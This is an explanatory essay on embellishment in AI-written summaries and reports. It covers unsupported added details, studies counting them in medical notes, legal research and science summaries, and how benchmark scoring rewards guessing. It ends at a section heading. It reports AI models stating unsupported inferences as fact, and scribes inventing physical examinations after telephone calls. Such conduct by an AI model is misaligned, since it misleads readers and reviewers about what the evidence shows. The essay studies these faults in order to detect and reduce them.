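# Embellishment in AI-written reports and why reviewers miss it

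## What embellishment is

Embellishment in AI-written text is the addition of plausible statements that the source does not support. People now use language models to summarise interviews and documents, describe photographs and explain medical records. The resulting reports should rest on their sources, but models often add details that fit the source well and appear nowhere in it. They write these details in the same flat tone as the rest, so a reader without the source cannot tell which details were added.

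### A worked example

In an invented example, a house record lists a 1930s terraced house, a table with two chairs, and a back room with a sewing machine and a cot. A model reports that "a young family lives here and uses the back room as a nursery and workshop". The sentence reads well, and many people would have guessed the same. To check it, a reviewer has to break it into six claims, where a claim is one statement that someone can check by itself.

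| Claim | What the record contains | Supported? | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house has a back room | A back room | Yes | No change |
| Someone lives in the house | Furniture, no entry on occupants | No | Someone may live here |
| The occupants are a family | Two chairs and a cot | No | An adult and a small child may live or stay here |
| The family is young | Nobody's age | No | Cut |
| The back room is a nursery | A cot in the back room | No | A small child may sleep in the back room |
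| The back room is a workshop | A sewing machine in the back room | No | Someone may sew in the back room |

One claim in six is supported. The same furniture could be in a rental house between tenants, or in the home of a grandmother who looks after a baby on Fridays. Even the claim that there is a nursery depends on dialect, since "cot" means a baby's bed in Britain and a folding camp bed in the United States.

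The rewritten claims are marked as inferences, so the reader can see that the writer is guessing and what the guess is based on. Marking works because a hedged mention asserts less. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), which is about image descriptions, classifies the ways a text can mention an object without asserting that it is there. One is a hedge, such as "possibly a bird". Another is a purpose clause, as in "a bench for people to sit on", which asserts that there is a bench but not that there are people.

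"Young" is harder to keep. If it means that the children are small, the line about the cot already covers it. If it means that the parents are young, the record has no evidence of their age, and "possibly young" would still suggest that it does. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about explanations of health data, where "may suggest stress" still goes too far if the data contain no evidence of stress. A faithful report would therefore leave the word out and say: "The house is a 1930s terrace. It has a table with two chairs and, in a back room, a sewing machine and a cot. A small child may sleep in that room, and someone may sew there. The record has no entry on occupants." This version is longer and duller, but the reader can still make the guess about the family.

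Real descriptions can be split up in the same way. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) splits a model's description of a bathroom photo into seven claims. Most are about objects a checker can look for, such as a sink or a mirror. The last is that the overall atmosphere "appears to be clean and well-maintained", which is much harder to check by looking. An automatic filter then removes doubtful claims, and at its strictest setting it keeps only the claim about the atmosphere.

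### What it is not

An embellishment is a plausible statement that a report presents as fact but that the source does not support. Researchers mostly call such statements "hallucinations", but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no consensus on what that word means. Early work used it for text that was unfaithful to a source, and later authors extended it to falsehoods about the world and conflicts with instructions or logic. The narrower term "embellishment" avoids grouping these different faults together.

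Embellishment differs from contradiction. If a model writes that a house dates from the 1960s and the record gives a different date, a reviewer can compare the two and see the conflict. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. Embellishments are extrinsic, so there is no conflicting line to find, and the reviewer has to search the whole source to establish that it doesn't support the added detail.

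Invented names and citations are also additions, but cruder ones. *HAD* (2025), a paper on automatic detection, has a separate category for "fabricated entities", meaning people, objects or concepts with no basis in the real world. A search can often expose an invented court case, but it can't confirm or rule out a detail such as the back room being a nursery.

Omission is the opposite fault, where the report leaves out information that is in the source. The two often occur together. The sentence about the young family leaves out the date of the house, the table, the chairs, the sewing machine and the cot, so the reader gets the conclusions without the objects that prompted them. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) classes an omission as an error when the summary would have been correct had it kept the missing detail.

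Finally, deception depends on the deceiver's internal state. *HACK* (2025) repeats an older distinction between a dishonest answer, which does not match the model's internal "beliefs", and an untruthful one, which is false whatever the model "believes". Whether a statement is an embellishment depends only on the text and the source, so a reviewer can identify one without assuming anything about what happened inside the model, and finding one is not evidence of an intent to mislead.

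### True and still unsupported

Suppose somebody visits the house and a young family opens the door. The report was right even though the record did not support it, so it was factual but not faithful. Faithfulness means that the source supports a claim, while factuality means that the claim is true of the world, whatever the source contains.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols. They work with quiz questions and short reference answers, but the logic carries over to any source. Let R be the source and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that the source gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the source contradicts it. Failing to support a claim (R ⊭ c) is weaker than contradicting it, and embellishments fall in between, where neither R ⊨ c nor R ⊨ ¬c holds. The two standards then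 flag a text under different conditions:

- Faithfulness: flag the text if it has any claim c with R ⊭ c.
- Factuality: flag the text if it has any claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific factual claim that is false.

The faithfulness and factuality tests give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the source. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail added, which fails on faithfulness and passes on factuality. The word "specific" covers things like dates, names and numbers, so a remark that the house feels homely can pass the factuality test because nobody can show it to be false.

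Studies differ considerably on how often such additions are true. Maynez and colleagues had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in summaries from the same collection by a model called BART. Of the items added without support, 441 were true and 421 were not. For example, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The count of false items is somewhat too high, because it includes items the annotators could neither prove nor disprove online. The studies also used different units, stretches of text in the first and single items in the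 second. Still, a higher share of true additions from BART makes sense, because Maynez and colleagues had already found the highest share in models with prior training on large amounts of general text. If models keep learning more about the world, a check for truth alone will let more unsupported claims through.

A true embellishment still misinforms the reader about the evidence. A housing officer who reads that a young family lives in the house will assume that somebody recorded the occupants, and may not send anyone to ask. Some additions are harmless or even welcome, and Maynez and colleagues would accept true ones that improve a summary. Review standards also differ on permissible inference, the conclusions a report may draw from its source without marking them as inferences. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) would let a clinical note state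 a likely diagnosis that follows from the symptoms.

### The usual kinds

The most familiar embellishments are inferences about people, which people make as readily as models do. van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, looked at captions that paid workers wrote for photographs, supposedly from the image alone. One photograph shows a young blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms. Four of its five captions go beyond the picture; in one, a boss is scolding a worker. van Miltenburg sorted such unwarranted inferences into six groups: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found the same habit among Dutch and German describers, who often took a woman with an infant to be the mother.

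Models also embellish when they summarize conversations. In one dialogue that Ferracane and colleagues studied, Peyton asks for a video game and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter, though Peyton could as easily be a partner. They call this "circumstantial inference", meaning a statement that the conversation suggests but does not directly support. They think such guesses can be reasonable in small talk, since speakers leave out what both already know, but they consider it more serious to infer that someone has diabetes from a talk about blood sugar.

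An embellishment can add a purpose, meaning what a thing is for or why somebody is doing something. In one of van Miltenburg's captions, a man fastens a climbing harness "in order to have some fun". *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a collection of texts with human-marked errors, classifies added purposes as "unsupported detail", along with added causes, attributes and recommendations. The category also covers cases where a model fills in blank fields. For example, a restaurant's record has no value for ambience, but the description calls the place "casual", or a record leaves an amenity unspecified, but the description reports that the restaurant lacks it.

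When the source is a document, embellishment can include unsupported claims about its intention or audience. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok and asked questions a reporter would ask. Most of the errors involved no invented names or numbers. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as "intended for legal practitioners" when nothing in the documents said so. They also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain fact about TikTok. This adds no new detail, but it changes the claim, because the source supports only the statement that the senator said it.

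When someone asks a model to explain data, the embellishment is usually an unsupported cause. Zhu and colleagues gave models records from students' phones and other devices and asked about days on which a student's sleep, activity or mood fell below that student's usual level. The models generally described the drop correctly and kept events in the right order, but they attributed the drop to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, which the data did not establish. Zhu and colleagues call this "epistemic overreach" and stress that the term applies even when the explanation is true.

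Significance covers judgements of importance, quality or seriousness. Huang and Lane describe unsupported words like "cozy" and "popular" as "a distinct form of embellishment", and separately list the habit of stretching a single example into a general rule. A report on health data can similarly present one bad night as a worrying sign. These additions are the hardest to pin down because they change the weight given to the source's contents and may add no separate fact that a reviewer could look up.

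### From source to reviewer

Someone gives an AI model the source, the model writes the report, and a reviewer (a person or another AI model) checks it before it reaches its reader. The reviewer may have the whole source, part of it, or only the report.

A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by computing a probability for each possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Those probabilities depend on the source, which is part of the input, but also on everything in the training text about houses with cots.

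Developers then train the model on human ratings. People compare or score several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to predict these judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

A review can therefore determine whether anyone uses the report, as it stands or after correction. When the review is part of training, it can also determine the model's score. Huang and Lane argue for marking the exact words that lack support, so that an editor can cut those words and keep the rest, and training can penalise them alone.

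The first decision depends largely on how the reviewer interprets the sentence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues that the usual categories describe only the text, so a hedged addition that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. If a reviewer approves the sentence about the young family, it may go into a file, where the next reader could mistake it for part of the record.

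In training, a missed embellishment earns the model the same score as a supported claim, or a better one if the rater liked the detail. The scoring standard matters as much as the reviewer's diligence. Cao and colleagues trained a summariser with a penalty for every name, date or number that an automatic checker judged false. Additions that the checker judged true kept their ordinary reward even if the article didn't support them, so the summariser had no incentive to stop adding them.

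## How often it occurs, and why the counts disagree

The scoring standard also affects how many embellishments researchers find. Recent counts of faulty AI output range from under 3% to over 95%. Some of that spread comes from real differences between models and tasks, but much of it depends on whether researchers count single claims or whole reports, and on how they tell reviewers to treat plausible inferences.

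### Questions about a set of documents

Hagar and colleagues collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers on the TikTok litigation, the sort of file a reporter builds for an investigation. They wrote five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for banning TikTok to a narrow one about the arguments in a single Supreme Court case, to be answered point by point with page numbers for the testimony. They put every question to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, which left 40 responses in total. One author read the responses sentence by sentence and marked the errors.

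Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) had at least one error. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15), which attaches citations to its answers, and 40% for each of the other two tools. The paper gives conflicting counts for those two, though the rate is 40% either way. In the methods section, ChatGPT has only 10 responses because of the upload limit, but in the results section Gemini has 10 (4 of them faulty) and ChatGPT has 15 (6 faulty). The methods section is probably right. Five errors made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 errors. Gemini averaged 4 errors per faulty response, NotebookLM 3 and ChatGPT 1.5. With six faulty responses from Gemini and four from ChatGPT, the total is exactly 36, while the reverse gives 31.

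Most of the errors were unsupported descriptions of documents or lost attributions, like the earlier examples. Half the errors received the middle grade of severity, which covers false but plausible statements. Five received the top grade. In one of those, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. A few responses also contained invented quotations.

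The count depends heavily on one person's judgement. There was no second annotator, so we can't tell how often another reader would have agreed, and readers are likely to disagree about errors like these. If a tool describes a newspaper article as "written for a general audience", the description is probably true, and an annotator who accepts obvious inferences would not have counted it as an error. The sample is also small. Twelve out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 45%, and NotebookLM's lead over Gemini is a difference of four responses. Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional. They tested the mid-2025 versions of the tools on a single topic, so the study is better evidence of the kind of error to expect than of how often it occurs.

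### Medical notes from three products

A much larger count comes from medicine, where "AI scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes. They work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading readers that error rates need careful evaluation. They did not use the company's products to produce the figures, and they published their prompts and every error they confirmed.

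Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, looking for a single known type of error on nearly every pass, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. It rated 5,898 of these important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 candidates that survived came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed failure.

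Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations after telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had an examination section, which described the rash. Fox and colleagues found such write-ups for ten consultations, but they give no rate because they had no reliable list of which other consultations were remote.

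The products also made up missing details about patients' identities. When a recording garbled one patient's name, the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another note described a patient who said his name was John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". In ordinary use, a clinic's system might have supplied the name, sex and date. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

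Even so, the 31.3% figure includes errors other than embellishment. Only 29% of the confirmed findings were additions. A third were misstatements of something that did come up, such as a wrong dose, and 23% were omissions.

The figure is also hard to compare with rates that use another unit. Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. That sounds far better than one note in three. But suppose that each sentence has the same probability p of containing an error, independently of the others. A note of n sentences then contains at least one error with probability

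1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0147 and 25 sentences per note, the formula predicts that 31% of notes will be faulty, so the two rates could describe the same notes. Errors tend to cluster, as they did in the TikTok test, which makes the actual share of faulty notes lower than predicted.

### How the review instruction moves the count

The audit's main lesson is about the instruction to the reviewer. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same notes, transcripts and settings but a different instruction.

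The original instruction, which Fox and colleagues call strict, was to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and to reject it when in doubt. It excused paraphrase, documentation conventions, clinically trivial discrepancies and "justified clinical inference". The new instruction, which they call lenient, was to ask whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

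| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same model and evidence, changing the instruction raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. It moved 902 candidates from rejected to upheld and none the other way. Swapping one model for the other had a smaller effect, although it doubled the share of notes with a failure. Adding a second model and a tie-breaker to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference.

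Two reviewers who both call themselves strict could resolve the same doubt in opposite ways. This reviewer was strict about what justified an accusation, and so gave the note the benefit of the doubt. Researchers who study summaries usually mean that the reviewer is strict with the text. *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, prompts a "strict faithfulness evaluator" to reject every unsupported inference and count any doubt against the sentence.

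Neither 9.3% nor 79.0% can be taken as the true share of real errors, because no independent answer key exists. Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians, one of them an author, to judge separate samples without knowing what the models had decided. The clinicians judged 32 of the 33 confirmed errors to be real, but also all 13 of the rejected candidates. This suggests that clinicians apply something closer to the lenient instruction, but the 13 came from candidates that the models had rated important. People asked to check an alleged error may also tend to agree with it.

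The strict instruction also changed the mix of errors that remained. Over the whole audit, the reviewing models upheld 32% of the alleged errors in doses and measurements. They upheld only 8% of the cases where a note allegedly presented history as an examination, and under 5% of those where it allegedly presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but for the other two kinds of error they must judge how much a sentence asserts. A count that includes only errors that a strict reviewer cannot dispute will therefore tend to understate embellishment, because a plausible addition is easy to defend.

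### Which inferences a report may draw

These instructions reflect a dispute about what a report may infer from its source. Under a strict standard, the source must state a claim or trivially imply it. Under a lenient standard, the report may also state as fact what a competent person would conclude from the source.

Researchers at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, defend the lenient standard in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They generated notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients and had an AI judge check them twice. The first time, the judge flagged anything the conversation did not explicitly support, which averaged 35.2% of the content. The second time, it accepted clinically reasonable inferences, and the average fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

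Inference accounts for only part of that fall, because the researchers changed several things at once. The second judge could also look up terms in medical databases, treated brand and generic drug names as equivalent, and searched for support among facts from the whole conversation. For one sample note, the paper lists ten claims that the first judge flagged and the second accepted. Five of them only substitute an equivalent term, such as "nausea without emesis" for nausea without vomiting, or "lisinopril" for its brand name, Zestril.

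A strict but sensible reviewer would accept most of those too. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) sets out a labelling scheme for summaries that counts knowledge of the language as part of the source and only other knowledge of the world as external. The remaining five claims are real inferences, including two diagnoses that the doctor never named. The close match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims but disagree about which ones.

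The best case for leniency is that a medical note should explain the doctor's reasoning to the next doctor. The patient in the sample has had burning stomach pain after meals for three weeks, has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, and thinks his father had ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never states a diagnosis. Without an inferred working diagnosis in the note, the next doctor would have to reconstruct the reasoning. The Augnito researchers also warn that penalising such inferences could teach models to write notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete.

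A strict standard can also penalise good human writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those from five language models. On a collection of science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the checkers accepted only the source as evidence, but their scores recovered when the checkers could also consult outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to context that human writers add deliberately.

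By contrast, *AgenticSum* (2026), which also deals with clinical summaries, has annotators reject any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. The best argument for this rule is that embellishments are plausible by definition, so a reviewer who accepts whatever seems reasonable will accept most of them.

In the Augnito sample, the second judge accepted the phrase "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. The note also gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions. It lists a "15 pack-year" smoking history, a measure that multiplies packs per day by years of smoking, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. These details look reasonable because a doctor might well have recorded them.

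Under a lenient standard, reviewers must also agree on what is reasonable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A strict reviewer also makes judgement calls, but can settle more of them by searching the source.

The two standards give very different results for the sentence about the young family in the 1930s terrace:

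| Claim | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| The house has a back room | Supported | Supported |
| Someone lives in the house | Unsupported | Supported, since it is furnished |
| The occupants are a family | Unsupported | Supported, since a cot suggests a child and a carer |
| The family is young | Unsupported | Unsupported, since the record has nobody's age |
| The back room is a nursery | Unsupported | Supported, since it has a cot |
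| The back room is a workshop | Unsupported | Doubtful, since it has one sewing machine |

In the same model-written sentence, the strict reviewer flags five of six claims and the lenient reviewer flags one or two. If they scored whole sentences instead, they would agree, because both find at least one unsupported claim in it.

The lenient standard is harder to defend for the house than for the stomach patient. A doctor's inference can tell some readers something they lack the training to work out themselves, but anyone who reads about a cot can think of a baby. The doctor who held the consultation can also correct the draft before signing it, while a model that has only the house record can't check its inferences with anyone.

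Even in medicine, much of the dispute is about wording. The Augnito researchers give "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of an inference they would allow in a note. The sample note has "Peptic ulcer disease", without "likely", although the doctor has only ordered tests so far. Adding "likely" would keep the diagnosis and show the next doctor that it is provisional.

The distinction also has legal consequences in Australia. According to Fox and colleagues, the regulator there treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes clinical conversations.

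### A separate category for the plausible

A reviewer with only two labels has to put every reasonable but unproven claim under one of them. *Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* (2026) avoids this with a middle category. Four models wrote reports on 36 patients' blood test results. An automated system extracted 3,035 claims from the reports, searched for scientific evidence on each, and labeled each one supported, plausible or unsupported.

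Of the claims, 2.7% were labeled unsupported. Another 30.2% were labeled plausible, because they made biological sense but the system could not verify the full chain of evidence behind them. A researcher who used only two labels, supported and unsupported, could have published a failure rate of either 2.7% or 32.9% from the same reports, depending on how they classified the plausible claims.

The middle category also changes how the models compare. The unsupported share was low for all four, from 1.7% for GPT-5.2 to 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. At 39.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest share of plausible claims, which the system could neither confirm nor dismiss.

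These figures measure factuality more than faithfulness, because the system compared claims with the scientific literature. About 61% of the claims appeared in only one model's report, even though all four models had the same patient data.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Some embellishments only widen a finding, without adding a new person, purpose or cause. One clinical trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, so it covers any dose for any length of time.

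In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this pattern in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. A conclusion counted as broad if it applied to a whole category of people or things instead of the people studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action. A summary counted as overgeneralized only if its conclusions went further than those in the original text.

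They also tested what happens when the user asks for accuracy. One version of the request simply asked for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
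| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy led to more broad conclusions from every model Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (the number of summaries with one divided by the number without). The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.025). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this.

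Medical experts did better on the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Writers in a university press office, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than the experts.

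The study's measure is partly grammatical, so it can be applied reliably but is rather crude. A summary that changes "lowered the risk" to "lowers the risk" counts as broader, even if the finding is secure enough to justify the present tense. The models in the study are also old by now.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested more recent systems on a harder task, searching the web and writing a long report with citations. It defines a "smoothed" claim as a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than the documents as a whole justify. One AI agent collected passages in favour of each conclusion, another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it, and an AI judge scored the mismatch from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant a material overstatement.

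Each of the seven systems overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on each of four sets of questions. OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 systems, Luna and Sol, did best, and Google's Gemini Deep Research did worst, overstating 85% to 93%. The judge was probably somewhat harsh. A human annotator scored a sample of the same conclusions, and gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or more.

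In this study, telling the models to match their claims to the evidence helped, especially when they were given the evidence. When they had to search for it themselves, they seldom opened the documents they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and worked mostly from short search excerpts, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%.

For Claude Sonnet 5, the instruction alone reduced the share of overstated conclusions from 61% to 44%, supplying the full text of the cited documents alone reduced it to 51%, and doing both reduced it to 25%. For Luna, doing both reduced the share from 29% to 12%. The reports also became longer. In the example that Singha Roy and colleagues print, the first version said that a learning system's protection of old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although some of the cited work had successfully frozen it. The second version kept the main advice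 but listed freezing among the options.

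## Why models write it

The test by Singha Roy and colleagues showed that better sources and instructions remove only part of the problem. Much of the rest comes from how developers train models and score their answers.

### Filling in what reports usually contain

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that includes many finished reports, such as estate agents' listings and inspection notes. The writers had usually seen the place, so if they called a back room a nursery, they had a reason, even if they didn't write it down. Writers who didn't know what a room was for mostly left its use out, and few wrote "I could not tell what this room was for". The training text therefore contains many descriptions that give a room's use and very few admissions that the writer didn't know it.

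Suppose a model is working from the record of the 1930s terrace, which lists a cot and a sewing machine in the back room, and has written "The back room serves as". In an invented count of 100 similar sentences from the training text, 60 continue with "a nursery", 25 with "a bedroom", 14 with some other use, and 1 with a statement that the use is unknown. A model that has learned these proportions will write "a nursery" most often and will almost never write that the use is unknown. The cot in the record makes "a nursery" more likely, which is why the addition fits the source so well.

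The problem starts earlier, when the model begins a sentence about the room's use. Descriptions of houses usually cover who lives there and what the rooms are for, so the model is likely to begin such a sentence even if the record doesn't contain that information. It is then most likely to give the sentence a typical ending.

If this account is right, models should invent most where a report is expected to include an item that the source doesn't cover. The AI scribes that wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls fit the pattern, since a doctor's note normally has an examination section. A study of software bug reports comes close to testing this. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 reports from Mozilla projects under three headings: the steps that reproduce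 the bug, what happens, and what should happen instead. They instructed the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" under any heading that the report did not cover. Three of the researchers labelled the summaries and judged 12.3% of the segments to be fabricated and 47.9% incomplete.

This supports the account only indirectly. The model invented material even when explicitly allowed to leave a heading empty, as one would expect if the heading itself prompts the content. But Nirujan and colleagues did not compare headings that the source covered with headings it did not cover, so the model may not have been inventing material to fill gaps. Omissions were also almost four times as common as fabrications, perhaps because the summaries were limited to 90 or 180 tokens.

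### Facts with no pattern

A cot is at least a clue to how a room is used. Other facts have no pattern that a model could learn, but models state those too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

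Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing with a simpler task, which is to look at a plausible sentence and decide whether it is valid or an error. Any language model can serve as a judge in this task, if one accepts the sentences to which it gives a probability above some threshold and rejects the others. A model that wrote only valid sentences, with realistic probabilities, would also be a good judge. It follows that a model that judges badly must also write errors:

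error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid answers and |E| the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the sentences it accepts and the share of real text that those sentences make up. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict text better simply by rescaling its probabilities. When nothing in the training text distinguishes right from wrong, the error rate in judging can be close to one half, as with a coin toss, and the formula then puts the error rate in writing close to 1.

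An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), led to a rule of thumb for such facts. After pretraining, a model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The names of the people in a particular terraced house are facts of this kind. But the result covers only pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise wrote "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, so something must be causing models to keep guessing.

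### Guessing earns points

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame the way developers test models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know", even if p is small.

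Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of scoring. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. Even under its guidelines, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, shows how exam scoring hides the difference between wrong answers and unanswered questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the small model o4-mini answered 24% correctly without web access and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22%, so the older model was slightly more accurate. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26%, which implies that the newer model left about half of them unanswered.

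The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and tell the model the price. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a cost of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

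| Chance of being right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if errors cost 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Suppose a test asks what the back room of the terrace is for, and "a nursery" has a 60% chance of being right. The model should answer under exam scoring, but it should say that it doesn't know if each error carries a penalty of 3.

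The argument shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from this incentive. It also applies better to exams than to reports. An exam question requires an answer, but a request to describe a house doesn't necessarily include what each room is for. A model could leave this out without losing points, unless the scorer also rewards completeness. Many scorers do, and a checklist entry such as "describes the use of each room" creates the same incentive to guess as an exam question. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores higher than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing.

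The proposed penalty would also miss many embellishments, because it applies only to wrong answers. Someone probably does live in a house with a table, chairs and a cot. If the chance is 90%, a model facing a penalty of 3 should still state it as a fact, and would gain a point whenever the guess was true. The summariser that Cao and colleagues trained had the same gap in its incentives. To discourage true embellishments as well, the scorer would have to check whether the source supports a claim.

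### Human raters reward assurance

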